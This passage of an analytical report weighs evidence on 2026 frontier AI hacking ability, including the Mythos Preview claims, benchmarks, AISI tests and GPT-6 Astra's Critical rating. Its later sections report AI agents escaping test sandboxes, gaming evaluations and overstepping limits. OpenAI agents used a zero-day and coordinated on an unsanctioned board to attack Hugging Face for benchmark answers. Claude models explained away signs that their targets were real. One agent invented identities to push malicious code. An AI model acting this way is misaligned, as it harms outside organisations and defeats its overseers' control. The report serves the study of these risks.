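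Schneier made a more careful case a few days later in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), written with David Lie. They said the public had seen a "highlight reel". Only about 50 organisations could use the model, so outsiders couldn't find out how often it raised false alarms. Those organisations also make the kind of software most like the model's training data. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems got less attention, although an attacker who understood one of those fields might use the model against it very effectively. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academics, rather than reliance on one company's judgment.

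### The 198 reports behind the "thousands"

Tom's Hardware also pointed out that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws was based on 198 manual reviews. Anthropic had hired security contractors to check the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the pattern held for the remaining findings, the model would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

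The size of the sample is not the problem. If the 198 had been a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would have been

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.04,

or about four percentage points either way. But Anthropic did not choose them at random. It had another copy of Mythos Preview weed out weak reports, and sent the most severe of what was left to the contractors. The agreement rate may be lower among the rest, and it gives no indication of how many bad reports the filter removed.

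Anthropic had a partial answer, because it had concentrated on memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically, and had found no false positives in the video software FFmpeg. This is good evidence that the flaws exist but weaker evidence that they are serious. Anthropic judged that its showcase FFmpeg flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 16 years, was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit. Tom's Hardware was right to stress this, but wrong to say that the model could not exploit any of the Linux flaws it found, since Anthropic described an attack that turned an ordinary user's access into complete control of a Linux machine. The article also misreported about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects as 7,000 pieces of software.

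Outsiders could not examine most of the findings because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, and Anthropic did not want to help attackers exploit the rest. It did publish cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, so when Anthropic eventually publishes a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing those discoveries afterwards, but outsiders still can't tell how many false alarms it left out.

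### Who else could find the flaws?

Schneier had relied on a claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and so competes with what Anthropic was offering. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the function containing Anthropic's showcase flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, with some added context. All eight detected the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Results varied on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. One small model identified the whole problem, while another classified the code as robust.

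Fort acknowledged that giving a model the right function is a large hint. After a reader's challenge, AISLE also showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one was right every time.

False alarms matter because most code has no flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound ones. That makes about 500 false alarms, so only one alarm in 51 is real. AISLE's test is harder than ordinary scanning because a repaired function closely resembles a flawed one, so a model may raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use. But even a much lower rate would give a maintainer too many useless reports to handle.

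AISLE replied with a larger experiment. In Fort's *System Over Model*, a simple program used cheap models to scan the whole FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and found real bugs without being shown where to look. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counted three FreeBSD security advisories each for AISLE and Anthropic in April. In August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reported replicating discoveries like Anthropic's with ordinary commercial models and a specialised workflow. These results make it hard to argue that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws. It is less clear how much human expertise and computing the alternatives need to find each real flaw.

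Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, provided the sceptics' best practical example. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he never received the access he had been promised, and that someone else ran the model on curl's code and sent him the report. Curl's security team judged that, of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the report, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", though he noted that this was only one project and that modern AI tools were far better than older code analysers.

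Other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already prompted between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos Preview had a harder job than they did. There were still vulnerabilities left to find, however. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 more, four of medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another batch for October, one of them "rather significant". Some of these flaws may be newer than the May scan, but the 25-year-old one was already there, so the scan missed at least that one. A single scan by an unnamed operator is also weak evidence of the most the model could do.

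Results from Firefox, by contrast, support the claims about Mythos Preview's ability. Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs that Mozilla fixed in one version of the browser. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, even though Opus had already found some of the easier ones. Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, although it had found nothing that an elite human could not have found. Even Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), called this "an extraordinary number". According to a summary in daily.dev's *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 of the 271 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

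Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it had little reason to inflate the count because it had to fix these flaws itself. It is less clear how much of the increase from 22 to 271 came from the model. Mozilla had also built a system that ran many searches in parallel, and *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits other AI models too. Without a rerun of Opus 4.6 in the same system, nobody can separate the model's effect from the system's.

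In June Schneier went further than he had in April, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust unreleased data. The complaint about data is fair, but he would need the same data to support his own claim about Mythos.

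### Turning flaws into attacks

Nearly all of the sceptics' evidence is about vulnerability discovery. AISLE's models could discuss how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE did not show that any of them could build a working attack. Fort thought inventive exploit development was what set a model like Mythos Preview apart.

In May, Anthropic published better measurements of this in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026), which used two new benchmarks built by academic researchers. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and automatically checks how far it gets towards running code of its choice. All the models could trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview was able to run code of its choice on 21 of them. No other model did so on any flaw when run with the same software, though one did on two flaws with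 a proprietary setup. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of programs, with some standard protections switched off. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, which is a weakness, but the benchmark's creators verified the results and transcripts. The models were given the flaws, so the scores depend little on how widely they searched. These scores are the best support for Anthropic's claim of a "leap", and nothing in the curl or AISLE results contradicts them.

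### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell models, tested whole attacks as well as separate skills. In April, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment.

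OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon produced similar results. In May, after receiving a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, AISI published better results for the model in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| AISI test | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert CTF tasks | 73% (April report); 68.6% (comparison with GPT-5.5) | No figure given | 71.4% |
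| Corporate range | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 at first; 3 of 10 in May |
| Industrial range | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The Decoder reports that the gap between the two models on the CTFs is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5's two scores on the corporate range differ by a single run. Ten runs are also too few to establish much about the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. If it and GPT-5.5 were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, the checkpoint would still get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. Its success on the industrial range is additional evidence that it was stronger.

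The difference between the checkpoints explains some of the argument over whether Anthropic needed to restrict the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Schneier pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable and generally available. The Decoder likewise suggested that Anthropic's extra caution was unnecessary. That was a reasonable reading of the first results, but Glasswing participants had the stronger checkpoint.

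AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's range results in the winter had the same limitation. AISI planned to add defenders to future tests.

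### Seven months ahead, or on trend?

The most thorough attempt to settle the dispute was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which the research organisation published on 11 June. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measures of exploit development, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. A model's lead over the trend is then

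months ahead = (its score − the trend's value on its release date) ÷ (the trend's rise per month).

Epoch AI's analysis put Mythos Preview 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a benchmark that Anthropic helped to create, so the index is not fully independent of Anthropic's own testing. Older benchmarks such as Cybench were saturated and could no longer separate the models. Two days before the analysis appeared, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. It scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete operations, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

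Epoch AI was much less certain about discovery. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had put up to $100 million in credits into the search. Searching harder with an older model would also have produced some of the increase, though probably not in proportion to the spending. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could settle the matter. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves maintainers' time.

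A week earlier, Chris Meserole had told a US House subcommittee that the latest models showed no sudden jump. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, which had just announced a "leap". His evidence in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) came partly from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score would reach 87% by early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. This is weak evidence about hacking because the test does not ask a model to exploit anything. The test also had little room to reveal a jump, since even a perfect score would have been only 13 points above the forecast.

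Meserole also cited zero-days that AI systems had found since 2024, including 15 from Berkeley researchers and about 20 from Google in 2025. These show that AI systems had been getting better at finding vulnerabilities for some time, and Epoch AI agreed that earlier models were already very good at it. But there could still have been an unusually large advance in exploit development.

AISI's own trend also suggests that progress had sped up. AISI measures tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February AISI had estimated that the figure was doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. AISI could not say how far above, because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time. AISI also did not know whether the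 faster pace would last.

If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but steady progress would have produced an equally good model by about November 2026. Meserole was right that policymakers should have seen such a model coming, but they had several months less to prepare for its skill at exploit development than the trend implied.

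## OpenAI's Critical rating and break-ins by AI agents, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company could not yet tell whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

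OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, one of the two benchmarks on which Mythos Preview had done well in May. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off its usual safeguards. The test environment had no direct internet access, only software for installing packages. The agents found a zero-day in that software, used it to get out, and attacked Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold the benchmark's solutions.

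Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking benchmarks. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the attack. It also gave access to two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group.

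*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. Hugging Face believed that the purpose of the attack was to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

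The investigators had unusually good access, including six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had marked. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they said were often unreliable.

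### More break-ins during tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into three organisations during CTF exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake meant that they did. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

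Meta disclosed a similar lapse on 5 August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like the other companies' models. Google disclosed one in September. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs yet to do so. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May but reportedly took no information from them.

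| Developer | Real targets | How the models reached the internet | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | A zero-day | Zero-days and stolen credentials |
| Anthropic | Three organisations in the July report; a fourth incident in September | Configuration mistake | Weak passwords and other basic flaws in the first three incidents |
| Meta | One company | Configuration mistake | A security flaw |
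| Google | Three companies | Apparent configuration mistake | Guessed passwords and leaked logins |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes the same distinction between OpenAI's case and the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic. Menon gives the details of Google's case in *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Irregular, the security firm that had tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025, was involved in all the break-ins except OpenAI's. Meta blamed Irregular's configuration in a statement that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

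### What the break-ins prove about ability

Before July, the best evidence about whole attacks came from cyber ranges without defenders. But Hugging Face was a working company with a security team, and nobody had weakened its systems for a test. OpenAI argued that the incident showed its models' "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", which was plainly true for Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the attack "very sophisticated". One of the outside investigators, writing personally on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

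Hugging Face's defences are harder to judge. The agents entered through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users, which the company considers an especially exposed part of AI platforms. Fouad Matin of OpenAI had predicted in December that any defended environment would catch such agents. Hugging Face did catch them, but only after they had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old ones had been slower.

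The attackers were also seven hundred agents working together, so their results are a poor guide to what a criminal could do with one subscription, though they may fairly indicate what a well-funded state could do.

Anthropic's incidents are worrying for the owners of weak systems, but they provide almost no information about hardened ones. Claude found no complex flaws, and Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, thought the incidents "less impressive" than OpenAI's. In one of them, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company. An intruder with that many targets needs little skill. If only one system in 2,000 had a weakness that the model could use, the chance of finding at least one among 9,000 would be 1 − (1999/2000)^9000, or about 99%. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had noticed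 the intrusion.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos makes a similar point in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He treats both labs' incidents as failures of containment and argues that the controls that stop a human attacker also stop an AI one. He is probably right about the controls, but the victims evidently didn't have enough of them.

Some analysts suspected marketing again. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrased Anthropic as boasting, "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But a report about guessing weak passwords would be a poor advertisement for Claude's skill. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by Claude, but in September it gave a less flattering account, writing that Claude had been reckless and had tended to explain away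 evidence that its targets were real.

Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, and how the case differed from the Morris Worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. He had called the Mythos Preview announcement a PR play, but he did not question this attack.

### Astra's three announcements

On 7 August, with the Hugging Face investigation still under way, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical, the higher of the company's two danger levels. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

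By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to meet its Critical threshold. Two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow.

The rating delayed Astra's release very little, because OpenAI had already judged the safeguards sufficient when it announced the rating. The delay came earlier, in the weeks after OpenAI first suspected that Astra might be Critical. The rating is hard to dismiss as pure advertising, because OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and restricted a valuable product. But OpenAI itself decided how dangerous Astra was and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

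In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. This time it found that a model had reached Critical. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

### Two hardened targets, or many?

Astra's most quotable result, 100% on ExploitBench, is the least relevant to this definition. The benchmark supplies known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so it tests exploit development rather than discovery. Astra had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one complete success for full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the score might be inflated because Astra could have seen these old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead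 used a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, so memory cannot explain the whole improvement. Astra also found and used two zero-days, although the test was about exploiting known flaws.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym alongside the perfect score. The lower score may be more informative because ExploitGym covers many more programs, including the Linux kernel, and gives no credit for partial progress. But Wijk and colleagues found that some ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved, so 42.4% understates Astra's success on those that can.

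The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who had Astra attack widely used, hardened software. They gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but were not allowed to offer ideas. In a browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and after 29 hours had an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In an operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

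These results are impressive and much closer to the definition than any CTF score, but they cover only two hardened targets. OpenAI wrote that the software it tested "included" a browser and an operating system, and did not give the number of attempts or failures. Even if it tested only those two, a model that could break just half of all hardened systems would break two chosen at random a quarter of the time.

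In another, broader internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 programs resembling those in OpenAI's own systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days. However, OpenAI describes these programs as a first layer of defence that it does not rely on for security, so they hardly count as hardened critical systems.

On the published evidence, OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the "many" requirement in its definition. OpenAI's summary of the finding is also looser than that definition. It refers to "well-protected systems" and to work "without a person guiding each step", and it omits the requirement to cover every level of severity. The second route to Critical fits better, because Astra attacked hardened targets when given little more than a goal. Whether breaking a browser in a laboratory counts as a complete cyberattack is open to interpretation, and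 OpenAI did not say which route's criteria Astra had met.

The break-in at Hugging Face makes the boundary look even less clear. Agents picked a real company, found new flaws and carried out an attack in pursuit of a test score. That resembles the second route too, yet on 7 August OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Perhaps the unreleased prototype did the hardest parts, or perhaps OpenAI does not regard Hugging Face as a hardened target.

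The rating is still well supported as a precaution, because a warning threshold would defeat its purpose if OpenAI had to wait for Astra to break a long list of critical systems before applying it. The evidence is weaker for the rating as a measurement of Astra's hacking ability.

### Irregular's tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides the most detailed outside evidence on the model. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

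| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and they matched the models' results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The overall rise in scores is therefore more reliable than any claim about the level Astra has reached.

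On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete operations, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing in February and Mythos 5 had scored 36.7% in June. But Irregular measured essentially no improvement over seven months in evasion, the skill that matters most against an alert defender, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 53%.

Astra's attacks in these tests used zero-days in browsers, phones and databases. Some had limits. For example, one browser attack worked with an important layer of protection turned off. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

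That finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's success against a hardened browser and operating system. The targets may have differed, and OpenAI's experts gave Astra many helper agents and long runs. Irregular's sample of seven Elite challenges is also small. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 5% of the time. The two sets of results are compatible if Astra can break some hardened systems when given enough time, but that is a weaker claim than saying it can break "many".

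Irregular was not a detached judge, since it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and thanked the company for its commitment to testing. It had also just been involved in the other labs' break-ins, though it reported running the Astra tests without public internet access. Still, Irregular's article and OpenAI's system card both include the Irregular finding that least supports the Critical rating, so their working relationship does not seem to have led either company to suppress it.

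### Government testers

OpenAI had promised in August to have government agencies test Astra. AISI, a UK institute, had published assessments of the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but by late October its blog listed no similar assessment of Astra. It did list a finding that, in simulations, Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding is about Astra's behavior rather than its skill, but it complicates OpenAI's description of Astra as its best-behaved model.

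AISI had also found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations, so a raw score can overstate a model's skill unless someone checks how the model got it. AISI showed separately that allowing models more computing power changes their measured ability. Both problems affect comparisons between labs that set different limits.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes one of the institute's own tests, in July, in which agents deliberately given internet access took sustained action against real people and organisations. According to IT Brief UK, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

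AISI's most practical finding for defenders may be its estimate that GLM-5.2, the best model anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months. The gap between open and closed models was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also found that Kimi K3, another open model, was behind. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. Attackers can use open models too, without the restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra.

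### Results that outsiders could check

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November, were much easier to judge. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, so a serious weakness in it would affect far more than one program. An expert panel and NIST, the US standards agency, could use the published proofs to assess how much the discovery threatened real systems, and they judged that current standards stood. They did not need access to the model or trust in Anthropic's choice of examples, as outsiders had with the unpatched flaws behind Mythos Preview's claimed "thousands". The proofs do not, however, show how often the model fails.
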